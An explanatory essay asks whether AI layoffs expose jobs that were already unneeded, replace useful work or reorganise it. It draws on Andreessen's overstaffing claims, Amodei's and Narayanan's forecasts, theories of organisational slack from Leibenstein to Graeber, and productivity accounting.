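# Does AI expose wasted jobs or reorganise useful ones? The argument and the evidence

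## The claim that AI exposes jobs nobody needed

In March 2026 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that essentially every large company is overstaffed by at least 25 per cent, most by 50 per cent and many by 75 per cent. He called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for cutting the surplus jobs, as Angelo reported in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (2026). Andreessen gains if the public does not blame AI for lost jobs, because he invests in AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm he co-founded, manages over $90 billion and holds a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

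The remark is part of a wider argument, mostly about American office work. Some investors, executives and critics of corporate life hold that many jobs exist only because organisations are inefficient, and that AI will expose this existing surplus. Some opponents say that AI takes over useful work that people were doing, others that it changes jobs without removing many of them, and others that unneeded jobs will survive AI.

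An *exposed redundancy* is a job that the employer could have done without before AI arrived, but only now recognises as unnecessary. A *created redundancy* is a job that the employer needed until AI took over its tasks. *Reorganisation* means that tasks, staffing or reporting lines change while most of the work and most of the workers stay. *Wasted labour*, which Andreessen thinks large companies are full of, is paid work that an organisation could eliminate, with no new technology, without changing its output over time. Output has to be measured over time because a factory that dismisses its maintenance crew makes just as many goods the next day.

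Much of the argument depends on *labour productivity*, which is output divided by hours worked. Suppose 100 clerks each work 40 hours a week and together process 8,000 invoices, or two an hour. If 20 of them were doing nothing useful and the company dismisses them, the other 80 still process 8,000 invoices in 3,200 hours, or two and a half an hour. The figure is the same if all 100 were busy and the company replaces 20 of them with software. It is also the same if the company keeps everybody and uses the software to process 10,000 invoices. A 25 per cent rise in output per hour could therefore come from cutting wasted labour, replacing useful workers, or doing more with the same staff.

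### What Andreessen's estimate rests on

Andreessen's percentages allow two readings. A company "overstaffed by 50 per cent" might have 150 people for the work of 100, making a third of them surplus, or half of its people might be surplus. He did not say which he meant. In April 2022, according to LeadDev, he had tweeted that good big companies are overstaffed "by 2x" and bad ones "by 4x or more". If a company has twice as many people as it needs, half are surplus, and if it has four times as many, three quarters are, so the older numbers fit the harsher reading. He held this opinion months before ChatGPT came out, so he did not make it up to shield AI from blame for layoffs, and it cannot rest on anything AI has revealed since.

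Andreessen made the 2026 estimate in a podcast interview, 20VC's *Marc Andreessen on The Future of Venture Capital* (2026). He gave two reasons for saying that AI was not behind the cuts: he talks to the companies, and until December AI was not good enough to do the jobs they were cutting. Neither measures how many staff were surplus. The second gives some reason to doubt that AI was already doing the work of people dismissed in 2025, but employers can cut jobs or stop hiring before the technology is ready. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described companies that were holding back job listings until they could tell whether AI would do the work better. The second reason also doesn't apply to later cuts. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, laid off 40 per cent of its staff in February 2026 and said that most companies were late in doing the same, though Angelo notes that Dorsey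 attributed some of the cuts to earlier overhiring.

Andreessen also attributes the surplus to two causes that have different implications. He says companies lost all discipline in hiring during the Covid pandemic because employees had become icons on a screen, and he also points to the rise in interest rates from zero to 5 per cent. Overhiring can leave people without enough to do. Higher rates, however, make a company abandon projects that would have paid off some years later, and the people on those projects may have been fully and usefully busy. Dismissing them reduces the company's future output, so their work was not wasted.

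### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AI reveals unneeded jobs may mean that trying to use AI for a task can show that the task was never needed. Before a company can hand a task to software, somebody has to write down what goes in, what should come out and who uses the result. Occasionally the company discovers that nobody uses it, and then it makes sense to stop the task.

Others mean only that AI prompts managers to check whether jobs are needed. Axios asks its managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves the post. A manager writing that explanation may discover that the post has no clear purpose, whatever AI can do. A recession, a new owner or a difficult budget round could have led to the same discovery, so in this version of the claim AI is little more than the occasion for the review.

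Andreessen's version is weaker still, claiming only that AI gives managers an excuse investors will accept for cutting people they already knew or suspected they didn't need. Critics call this AI washing, which means blaming AI for a job cut that has other causes. The suspicion is natural when executives report no gain from AI and some cut jobs anyway, as in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). But a company short of cash may also dismiss useful people and cite AI. Showing that AI did not cause a layoff therefore does not show that the jobs were waste, and Andreessen's argument needs both to be true.

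### Four things called waste

Critics also disagree about what counts as waste, and some mean work that serves no one. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen's firm, complained of "BS jobs" at big companies and said it was not "crazy to believe" that half of Google's white-collar staff does no real work, Quartz reported. He pointed to the billions a year Google had spent on projects that went nowhere. But failed projects are poor evidence of useless work. Andreessen told 20VC that in venture capital, losing $10 million on a failed start-up is a small mistake compared with missing the next Google. A company that funds many research projects can defend its failures in the same way.

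Overstaffing is a different complaint, in which the work is useful but too many people are doing it. Amazon doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021, and by March 2026 it had cut nearly 30,000 workers within a year to remove layers of management and bureaucracy. This waste is hard for any one worker to see, because each person does something useful and no particular job is surplus.

Some work exists only to patch a bad process. The consultant Brad DeMent (2026), in *AI productivity starts with redesigning the work*, describes how a company turns an order into cash. Sales takes the order, the supply department fulfils it, and finance sends the invoice and collects the money. Every department can meet its targets while the customer gets late deliveries and wrong bills, because things go wrong at the handoffs. Somebody has to chase the missing order and correct the bill. The company cannot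 dismiss that person without letting the errors reach customers, but it would not need the person if it repaired the handoffs.

Finally, some work profits the firm but not society. Suppose two phone companies offer much the same service, and each employs a hundred people to win over the other's customers. Neither can stop alone without losing business, but if both stopped, the country would have just as much phone service. AI is unlikely to expose such jobs, because the employer wants the work done. They are not wasted labour in the sense used here, which concerns only the output of the organisation that pays for the work.

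The same job can fall under any of these headings. For example, an analyst at a company that sells office desks might compile a sales report every week.

| What is true of the report | What the post is | What the company loses if it drops the post and has no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No manager has opened it for a year | Work that serves no one | Nothing |
| Managers rely on it, and three analysts share what would fill one person's week | Too many people on useful work | Nothing |
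| Sales and finance keep customer lists that disagree, and the analyst's time goes on reconciling them | A patch on a bad process | Correct bills, until it merges the lists |
| The sales team uses it to take customers from a rival with equally good desks | Profitable to the firm, of no use to society | Sales, which the rival gains |
| Managers use it to decide what to stock, and it takes one person a full week | Needed work | Good stock decisions |

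A colleague would see the same spreadsheet in every row. If the company dismisses the analyst after buying an AI tool that writes the report in a minute, its staff records will list one post lost to AI in all five cases. But the job was already redundant in the top two rows, whereas AI made it redundant in the bottom two. The row with the customer lists is harder to classify. If the company could have merged the lists with software it already had, the analyst's work was wasted; otherwise, the analyst was needed. The two lists would also keep disagreeing if the AI tool took over reconciling them. DeMent complains that companies expect AI to remove inefficiencies that their own organisation keeps producing.

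### The rival views

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, warns that AI could replace people who are doing useful work. In May 2025 he told Axios that it could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. He and others fear that employers will first stop opening new posts, then stop refilling old ones, and then replace the remaining staff with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", as Lichtenberg recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026).

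Amodei sounded different in May 2026. "If you automate 90% of the job", he said, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent, which grows to fill the working day and multiplies output by ten. The arithmetic is right. If AI does 36 of the 40 hours that a piece of work used to take, the worker can finish ten such pieces in a 40-hour week. But the employer needs all its staff only if customers want ten times as much, and if they want twice as much, it needs a fifth of them. Amodei was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Lichtenberg, in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026), points out that this adjustment takes time, and that Amodei said on the same occasion that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. Amodei added that companies can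 choose between the same output with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and more output with the same resources, which "requires creativity".

By June Amodei was gloomier again. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic tries to help customers do more with their existing workforce, but that significant and enduring job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI replicates human cognition so broadly. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), published the same month, acknowledges that the company cannot say how much displacement to expect. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far, apart from weaker hiring of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Amodei's five years run to 2030, so that finding counts against the shortest timeline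 in his forecast but not the longer ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to rearrange work. Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich. The meat shrinks as AI does more of the core task, and the bun grows as people spend more of their time on supervision and checking. According to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026), Narayanan expects AI to do for mental work what cranes did for physical work, where people still build skyscrapers but no longer carry the steel.

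Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI has its effects when organisations deploy it, not when laboratories develop it. Deployment depends on product design, users' learning, and changes in rules and structure that often require many people to act together. Improving the model does not remove those obstacles. The rapid technical progress of 2026 therefore does not refute their view, as they said before any such breakthrough, but large and sudden job losses would. They are not AI sceptics, and they place their expectations for labour at the more aggressive end of the range among economists. If they are right, waste is also harder to recognise, because a growing number of checkers and supervisors looks, from outside, very like the bureaucracy that Andreessen complains of. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the checkers catch errors that matter.

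Other doubters argue that unneeded jobs exist but will survive, because they serve purposes other than output. Richard Hanania, a political writer, argued in November 2026 that a middle manager may keep staff whose reports AI could write, for motives such as having people to boss around. Hanania and Andreessen can agree that offices are full of surplus staff, but they disagree about whether the surplus is a mistake that managers will correct once they have a pretext, or something managers want.

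### Why the difference matters

The cause of a dismissal affects where the worker can look for another job. An analyst dismissed because one company had too many may find another that is short of analysts, but someone whose tasks AI has taken over will meet employers everywhere with the same reason not to hire, and may have to change occupation. The cause also affects which government policies are suitable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's companion to Amodei's essay of the same name, proposes incentives for firms that keep and redeploy their workers, training grants and wage insurance, with expanded unemployment insurance as the priority if matters get worse. Incentives to keep staff give people whose work AI has just taken over time to adjust. If the job was already unnecessary and the firm does not redeploy the worker, the incentives pay the firm to keep wasting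 that worker's labour.

A company can harm itself by misjudging which case it is in. If the jobs were unnecessary before AI, it can cut them now without using it. If it expects AI to do the work, cutting jobs before the tools are ready reduces output, and DeMent warns that some companies are already making staffing decisions based on gains that have not yet appeared. If a job exists to make up for a bad process, the company has to fix the process first.

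Forecasts for the coming decade depend on whether AI is exposing old waste or making useful work redundant, because old waste can run out. If a fifth of all paid hours were wasted, ending the waste would raise output per hour by 25 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is about 2.3 per cent a year, after which the growth would stop. Total output would grow only if the people concerned moved on to useful work. Redundancy that AI creates, by contrast, can continue for as long as AI takes over further tasks.

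Published forecasts predict disruption from AI but don't settle whether it will expose wasted jobs or reorganise useful ones. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of American workers, and the McKinsey Global Institute projects that 6 to 16 million may have to change occupation by 2035. Lichtenberg, who reports both figures, adds that Goldman expects the losses to speed up in a downturn, because the share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. The same pattern would appear whether employers waited for a slump to act on technology they already had or used the slump to let go of people they already did not need.

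## Why an organisation might employ people it does not need

Harvey Leibenstein (1966) argued in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* that firms lose a lot by getting less than they could out of the staff and machines they already have, which he called X-inefficiency. Most economists used to assume that competition had already removed such waste, since a company that pays people it does not need has higher costs than its rivals and ought to have to cut the surplus or go out of business. Leibenstein argued that X-inefficiency costs far more than monopolies and tariffs, which draw workers and money into the wrong industries. The losses from these were very small in the studies he collected. By one estimate, monopoly cost the United States 0.07 per cent of its national product in 1929.

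Much of his evidence came from advisers sent by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, to factories in India, Israel and several other countries. They rearranged machines, changed working methods or introduced payment by results, and bought little or no new equipment. Output per worker rose by 5 per cent in a Thai cigarette factory, by 30 per cent in an Israeli locomotive repair shop and by about 100 per cent in some Indian engineering firms. In Egypt, the labour productivity of one oil refinery was for years nearly double that of another less than half a mile away. The less productive refinery then began to improve quickly under new managers, with the same workforce.

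Leibenstein admitted that nobody had shown these firms to be typical. The gains also do not show how many workers were surplus. If a badly laid-out factory dismisses half its workers without moving its machines, output falls. Like the company whose analyst reconciles two customer lists, the factory has to fix the process before it can do without the workers.

### Why competition leaves waste in place

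Leibenstein gave several reasons why firms operate at higher costs than they need to. Employment contracts do not specify how hard or how carefully people should work. Managers do not know the best way to make a product and have to experiment. Good management is hard to buy. Competing firms also copy one another, and each may judge its costs by the industry's average. If every firm aims for a unit cost of £40 plus half of last year's average, an average that starts at £100 falls to £90, then £85, and eventually settles at £80, even if every firm could produce for £60. A newcomer producing at £60 would disrupt this pattern, so it matters how easily outsiders can enter the industry or buy firms in it.

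Managers may know about waste and still not end it, so AI may not end unneeded jobs simply by revealing them. Leibenstein (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that advisers often suggested improvements that would apparently have cost nothing but that managers never introduced. Some Indian and Pakistani firms did adopt the new methods, but had gone back to the old ones by the time the advisers returned a year or more later.

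The Chicago economist George Stigler led what Perelman (2011, *Retrospectives*) calls a "firestorm of criticism" of the 1966 article. He objected that people who take it easy at work are producing leisure, which they value. On this view, an undemanding job is part of the pay, so an employer who makes the job harder may have to raise salaries or lose good people.

Richard Cyert and James March, in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, described a company as a coalition whose members settle for results that are good enough. Costs drift upwards while profits are high because nobody presses for savings, but managers look for savings and find them once profits fall below target. *Organisational slack* is the staff, time or money an organisation has beyond what it needs for its present output. Cyert and March thought slack was useful because a firm with some of it can get through a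 bad year without its members fighting over what remains.

In a satirical essay of 1955, the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson argued that offices add staff whether or not there is more work to do, because "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". In his account, an official who feels overworked asks for two subordinates, because sharing the work with a colleague would create a rival. The subordinates then write memos to each other, which the official has to read. Parkinson noted that between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships in the Royal Navy fell by two thirds, while the number of Admiralty officials rose by nearly 80 per cent. More complicated ships might account for some of the increase. But if Parkinson is right, an organisation cannot find its surplus staff by looking for idle people, because everyone is busy.

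Shareholders have reason to object to unneeded staff, but they do not run the company. The American economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good investments tend to spend it on growth, because running a bigger company brings them more power and pay. Debt and the threat of a takeover restrain them. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied what managers did after American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. They reported in 2003 that the protected firms raised wages, especially for white-collar staff, and closed fewer old plants. The firms also opened fewer new plants, which managers bent on growth would not have done, and their productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers prefer a quiet life. Such a manager might keep surplus staff for years to avoid the unpleasantness of dismissing anyone.

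Workers can also make a firm keep more staff than it needs. A firm with few competitors earns more than it needs to stay in business, and a union that can threaten a strike may win part of the difference, either as higher pay or as *work rules*, agreed limits on who may do which task and how many people must be present. Everyone can then see that the crew is larger than the job requires, as in American iron ore mines before foreign competition arrived, so better information about the waste changes nothing while the union keeps its power and the firm keeps its profits.

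### Why slack should go in bursts

If costs drift up in good years and managers cut them in bad ones, firms should shed slack in bursts. Koenders and Rogerson (2005), in *Organizational dynamics over the business cycle*, showed that this can happen even when managers know exactly how much waste their firm has and want to remove it.

Their firm starts small and efficient. When demand grows, it switches to a large-scale method that needs fewer workers for each unit of output. But it does not yet know how to organise itself at that size, so some people duplicate others' work or do unnecessary tasks. The firm employs *ay + φ*, where *y* is output, *a* is the labour needed per unit and *φ* is the wasted labour, which does not change with output.

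In each period, the manager can either run production or reorganise. Reorganising takes attention away from production, so each unit of output needs a fraction *η* more labour, and the firm employs *(1 + η)ay + φ* while it reorganises. The attempt succeeds with some probability, removing the waste from the next period on. The manager therefore weighs a temporary loss that rises with output against a lasting saving that does not depend on output.

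Suppose that production takes 200 workers in a boom and 150 in a slump, and that four more do unnecessary work. Reorganising to remove that work takes a year, succeeds at the first attempt and raises the labour needed for production by 20 per cent during that year. This uses 40 extra worker-years in a boom but 30 in a slump. Waiting for a slump therefore saves ten worker-years, but wastes four for each year of delay. It is worth waiting two years, which wastes eight worker-years, but not three, which wastes twelve.

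When output returns to its peak and production again takes 200 workers, the firm employs 200 people instead of the 204 it had before. Firms put off more reorganising during longer booms, so Koenders and Rogerson expect jobs to return slowly after long expansions. They devised the model to explain the slow job growth after the recessions of the early 1990s and 2001, and found the same pattern in the recovery that began in 1970.

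The model can explain why a well-run firm might postpone removing a small surplus of workers, but not a large one. If the firm had 50 surplus workers, and so was overstaffed by 25 per cent, waiting one year would waste 50 worker-years and save ten, so the manager would reorganise at once. The huge surpluses that Andreessen describes need another cause, such as managers who do not know about the waste or do not mind it.

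In the model in Berger's *Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries* (2012), firms grow "fat" with unproductive workers in booms, lay them off in recessions, and then meet the returning demand without hiring. American labour productivity used to fall in recessions and rise in recoveries, but has done so much less since the 1980s. The model accounts for 55 per cent of that change and produces a jobless recovery of four quarters after the recession of 2007–09. Berger suggests that the change came when unions weakened and firms became freer to choose whom to dismiss. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *More on countercyclical restructuring and ZMP* (2011), he found larger changes in the states and industries where union coverage fell most. He calls this evidence suggestive, and it does not rule out that something else both weakened unions and changed firms' behaviour.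 A firm can also misjudge a recession and dismiss useful workers, then have to rehire when orders return.

AI could set off such a burst without a recession if it made reorganising less disruptive, or if it frightened managers as much as a slump does. But Koenders and Rogerson also assume that a firm becomes more wasteful whenever it adopts a way of working it does not yet understand. By the same reasoning, a company that reorganises its office work around AI may remove old waste but create new waste.

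### Jobs that serve the boss

In *Bullshit Jobs*, the anthropologist David Graeber (2018) argued that pointless work is spreading. He defined a bullshit job as one so useless or harmful that even the person who holds it cannot justify it, but must pretend otherwise. He sorted these jobs into five types. Flunkies make someone else look important, like a receptionist at a firm that nobody visits. Goons, such as lobbyists and telemarketers, work against other people's interests and are employed largely because rivals employ them too. Duct tapers deal with problems that the organisation could have fixed. Box tickers produce paperwork so that an organisation can claim to be doing something it is not. Taskmasters supervise people who need no supervision, or invent work for them.

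Not all of these people are wasted labour. Graeber's goons resemble the phone companies' rival sales teams, and his duct tapers resemble the staff who chase missing orders. Graeber was asking whether a job does the world any good, so a job he considered pointless can still be useful to the company.

Graeber's immediate causes include bad management, poor information and managers whose prestige depends on how many underlings they have. He thought these did not really explain the increase in unneeded jobs, because they do not show why such habits were more likely in 2015 than in 1915 or 1955. Waiters, barbers and shop assistants have made up about 20 per cent of the workforce for more than a century, while the number of administrators, consultants, accountants and clerks has grown. Graeber linked this growth to finance, which he thought profits mostly from creating and trading debt and can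 share its takings among a large staff. He added that nobody in power objects, because a busy population is politically convenient. No one needed to order the growth, just as Soviet officials with a full-employment target invented jobs without being told to.

The growth of office work does not show that the new jobs are useless. Graeber conceded that the category includes scientists, teachers and librarians. His belief that most of these workers think their jobs make little difference rests on surveys, and other researchers have since disputed it.

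Hanania's essay, as Lichtenberg recounts it, lists eight reasons an individual manager might keep staff whom AI could replace. The manager may want people to boss around, someone to share the blame when things go wrong, or loyal allies in struggles between factions. The last reason is "to not feel like a bad guy for cutting jobs". None of these reasons depends on whether a person or AI does the work. A loyal deputy is just as useful in a factional struggle after the company buys an AI tool, and a manager cannot easily share the blame with software that the manager chose. But the company has to pay the deputy, so the manager also needs superiors who do not look closely, and they are easier to find in a profitable company.

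Earlier technology gives Graeber and Hanania some support. In the year after ChatGPT came out, an essay in the American magazine Compact pointed out that much office work is so repetitive that far simpler software could have taken it over long ago. It mentions professionals who have secretly automated their own jobs and still collect the salary. If simple software did not end such jobs, more capable software may not either. The comparison is imperfect, though, because someone had to program the old software for each task, whereas an AI agent can follow instructions in ordinary language. Some of the jobs may have survived only because automating them was too much trouble.

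### When apparent waste is useful

Organisations sometimes need idle staff to respond quickly. Suppose a technician can deal with ten requests an hour, and requests arrive at random and vary in length. If eight arrive in an average hour, the technician is idle for a fifth of the time, and a standard queueing formula, 1 ÷ (10 − 8), gives an average of half an hour from request to solution. If the company sends the technician more work, so that 9.5 requests arrive each hour, the technician is idle for only a twentieth of the time, but the average request takes two hours. A consultant who measured only how busy the technician was would count the change as an improvement, despite the longer wait.

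A company may also keep idle workers through a slump because dismissing and rehiring them would cost more. Economists call this *labour hoarding*. These workers are not wasted labour, because keeping them avoids that expense and they can train others or improve methods until orders return.

A firm may also need people who seem only to check or pass on other people's work. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm in which junior workers solve routine problems and pass hard ones up to experts. The AI makes mistakes that look just like correct answers, so only someone who knows the subject can catch them. When AI takes over the juniors' tasks, the firm hires fewer juniors but wants them to know more, because they now check the AI's work. The firm can hire juniors who know less when AI helps them do the tasks themselves,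 or when it supports the experts, since asking an expert then costs the firm less.

In every version, as AI improves, each expert looks after fewer juniors at first and more only later. A company that cuts back its senior staff too early may therefore have nobody to handle the exceptions. The whole argument depends on firms having to check, so if AI became reliable enough for them to stop, they would lose this reason to keep the checkers.

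Some knowledge is hard to write down. A steel plant at Horndal in Sweden raised its output per hour by 2 per cent a year with no new investment. Leibenstein took this as a sign that the plant had not been making full use of its resources. The economist Kenneth Arrow attributed it in 1962 to learning by doing, meaning that the workers got better with experience. If Arrow was right, nobody at Horndal was surplus, and a firm that replaced such workers with newcomers would have lost the gain.

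Finally, most jobs consist of several tasks, and a single task that AI cannot do may limit how much gets done. Say an insurance assessor spends four hours on a claim, three of them reading and writing and one visiting the damaged house. If AI does the reading and writing, the assessor can settle at most four times as many claims, because each one still needs a visit. As in Amodei's example, a large office then needs all its assessors only if the number of claims also quadruples. An office with only one assessor has to keep that person even if little work remains.

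### Tasks that AI takes and tasks it leaves

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the standard model of how automation affects the demand for workers. In their model, production takes a range of tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. When machines become able to do more of the tasks, people lose those tasks. They call this the displacement effect. But demand for workers also rises when cheaper production lets firms sell more, which increases the need for the tasks people still do, and when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage.

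Suppose a product takes 100 tasks of equal cost, and people do 80 of them. If AI takes over 20 of those, workers' share of spending on the product falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Unless new tasks appeared, total spending would have to rise by a third for workers together to earn as much as before. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person displaces as many people as a much more productive one but lowers prices less, so it harms workers more. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly offset displacement in the United States in the four decades after 1947, but fell behind in the three decades after that.

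In this model firms waste no labour, because every task is necessary and goes to whoever does it most cheaply. The model can therefore represent created redundancy and reorganisation, but not exposed redundancy. If Andreessen is right that firms already have surplus staff, estimates that leave out this surplus will overstate the number of jobs lost to technology, because firms could have cut some of those jobs without it.

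Restrepo has since asked what happens if AI can do everything that people do, and Lichtenberg (2026) summarises his answer in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*. Computing power would still be scarce, so its owners would first use it for "bottleneck" work that the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy or advancing science. They might never bother to automate "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, design, customer support and the work of economists.

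Work can be useful even when it is not worth automating. A hotel needs its receptionist even if national growth does not depend on the job, and Restrepo remarks that if half of today's workforce stopped turning up, the economy would collapse. In his model, workers as a group earn no less than they did before AI, but their wages cannot rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace them, and their share of national income shrinks towards zero. The prediction about jobs holds only where computing power has better uses. If answering a customer by machine costs less than a clerk's wage, a firm will switch, however unimportant the work is to growth.

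### What each theory predicts

AI can remove a job that exists because of habit, comfort or bargaining power by changing the pressure on the people who protect it, but to remove a useful job it has to be able to do the work at a lower cost.

| Why the job exists | AI removes it if | AI reorganises it if | Little changes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm uses its staff badly (Leibenstein) | Rivals cut their costs and the firm has to follow | Managers redesign the process and use the same people to produce more | Rivals carry the same waste |
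| Slack or office growth suits the managers (Cyert and March, Parkinson, Jensen, Bertrand and Mullainathan) | Profits fall or owners insist on cuts | Managers move people to new duties to avoid dismissing them | Profits are good and owners do not press |
| A union has won extra posts | New competitors take the profits, or the union loses its power | The union gives up work rules in return for job security | The firm stays profitable and the union strong |
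| The firm has put off reorganising (Koenders and Rogerson, Berger) | A slump comes, or AI makes reorganising less disruptive | Demand grows enough to employ the surplus usefully | The boom goes on and the surplus is small |
| Staff bring a manager prestige, loyalty or cover (Graeber, Hanania) | Superiors notice the cost and refuse to pay it | Managers put the same people in charge of overseeing AI | Managers control their own budgets |
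| Spare staff, checkers and experienced workers protect future output (Xu and colleagues, Arrow) | AI can absorb the peaks and firms no longer need to check it | AI does the routine work and people handle the exceptions | Delays and errors cost more than the staff |
| One task in the bundle needs a person | Many people do the same job and demand does not grow | Demand grows as the work gets cheaper | That task takes up most of the time |
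| A person is the cheapest way to do a needed task (Acemoglu and Restrepo) | AI becomes cheaper, and neither sales nor new tasks make up for it | New tasks replace the lost ones | AI still costs more than the person |
| The work is not essential to growth (Lichtenberg on Restrepo) | Computing power becomes cheap enough to spare | People move into it from bottleneck work | Computing power has better uses |

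## How productivity data could tell old waste from new redundancy

A firm's output per worker can rise by the same amount whether it dismisses people it never needed or people whose work AI has just taken over. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 1,000 units a year, or ten each. Four things might happen when AI arrives.

| | What happens | Workers | Units a year | Units per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
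| Overstaffed firm | Twenty workers it never needed leave | 80 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| Automating firm | AI takes over the work of twenty useful workers, who leave | 80 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| Reorganising firm | AI takes over some of the work, and twenty people move to new tasks | 100 | 1,100 | 11 |
| Hasty firm | Twenty useful workers leave before AI can do their work | 80 | 900 | 11.25 |

The overstaffed firm and the automating firm have identical figures. Judged by output per worker, the hasty firm seems to have done better than the reorganising firm, although it makes a tenth less than before and the reorganising firm makes a tenth more. Output per worker is an average, so it rises whenever a firm loses workers who add less than the average, even if they were worth their pay. The hasty firm's twenty workers added 100 units, or five each. If a unit brings in £10,000 and a worker costs £40,000 a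 year, each of them brought in £10,000 a year more than they cost, and the firm is £200,000 a year worse off without them.

### Checks on a single firm

Other facts about the firms would tell the three kinds of job cut apart.

| What to look at | The staff were unneeded | AI replaced useful staff | The firm cut useful staff too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar firm without AI makes the same cut | Its output holds | Its output falls | Its output falls |
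| Order of events | The cut may come before the firm uses any AI | The cut follows the use of AI | The cut comes before the AI works |
| Output in later years | Holds | Holds as long as the AI works | Falls, then recovers if the firm rehires or the AI improves |
| Rehiring | None | Only if sales grow well beyond 1,000 units | For the same work, to get back to 1,000 units |
| Hours of those who stay | Unchanged | Unchanged | Longer, which hides part of the loss |

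The comparison with a similar firm is the most direct check, because wasted labour is by definition work that a firm can drop without new technology. But the similar firm has to be just as overstaffed, which can't be judged from its headcount. A long AI outage would be almost as informative. If the tools stopped working for a month, the overstaffed firm would keep working at its usual rate, while the automating firm would fall behind.

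A firm that cut jobs before it used AI had not yet replaced those workers with AI. It may have been hoping to, like the hasty firm, so the date of the cut is useful only together with what happened to output. A cut made after AI arrives is harder to interpret, because AI may have replaced the workers, or managers may have discovered while installing it that they were already surplus. The firm's own explanation is weak evidence, as Brookings, an American research institute, also warns, because firms sometimes blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons, a practice known as AI washing.

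Rehiring does not always mean the cut was a mistake. If lower prices raised the automating firm's sales to 1,300 units, it would need 104 people, more than it started with. The hasty firm, by contrast, rehires while its output is still below its starting level.

Job cuts can look harmless when the remaining workers put in longer hours. If the 80 remaining workers go from 40 hours a week to 50, they work 4,000 hours, the same as 100 people did before. If output also stays the same, output per worker rises by 25 per cent but output per hour does not change. American statisticians add an estimate of off-the-clock work to the hours that employers report, but a company's own records may miss it.

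The reorganising firm keeps its headcount, so the evidence has to come from what its workers do. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, track Americans who change activities without changing jobs. Since language models arrived, this switching has increased noticeably more among workers highly exposed to AI than among others. That fits reorganisation, but it doesn't show whether the activities they gave up had been useful.

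### What growth accounting records

National statisticians divide growth in labour productivity into parts. The formula, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the American agency's handbook, is approximately:

growth in output per hour = *s* × growth in capital per hour + (1 − *s*) × growth in labour composition + growth in total factor productivity

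Here *s* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines and software. Economists call a rise in capital per hour capital deepening. Labour composition reflects how skilled and experienced the workforce is. *Total factor productivity* is the output growth left over after accounting for measured growth in labour and capital.

Output per hour in American private business outside farming grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital deepening contributed 0.9 points, labour composition 0.4 and total factor productivity 0.8, which add up to 2.1 because of rounding. Capital per hour grew by 2.3 per cent, so *s* was about 0.4.

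The overstaffed firm buys no equipment, but 80 people now share what 100 used to, so its capital per worker rises by 25 per cent. With *s* at 0.4, and no change in hours or skills, the formula attributes a 9 per cent gain to capital deepening and a 14 per cent gain to total factor productivity, which compound to 25 per cent. If the automating firm's AI adds a tenth to its capital, capital deepening accounts for 14 per cent and total factor productivity for 10. The two sets of accounts differ only because of what the automating firm spent on AI. If it pays for AI as a service, its capital does not rise, because statisticians count the fee as a bought-in input and subtract it from the firm's output.

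Total factor productivity therefore measures more than technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists better management among the things that raise it, so it would include the gains that Leibenstein's factory advisers got by rearranging machines. It rises by about 3 per cent even at the hasty firm, because the formula implies that losing a fifth of the staff should reduce output by an eighth, and the firm's output fell by only a tenth.

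Statisticians also have to allow for firms using their staff and equipment harder when orders rise and less hard when they fall. In a slump, a firm might keep its 100 workers and make only 800 units. When orders return, output per worker rises from eight to ten with no new technology and no dismissals. A *utilisation adjustment* is meant to remove such changes from productivity figures.

Nobody can observe effort directly, so *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (Fernald, 2014) infers it from the length of the working week. Fernald reasons that a firm that needs more work asks its staff to work both longer and harder. He then subtracts the estimated change in utilisation from the growth of total factor productivity. The correction can be large. In the first quarter of 2026, unadjusted productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.18 per cent, while adjusted productivity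 fell at an annual rate of 2.13 per cent (San Francisco Fed, *Total Factor Productivity*, 2026).

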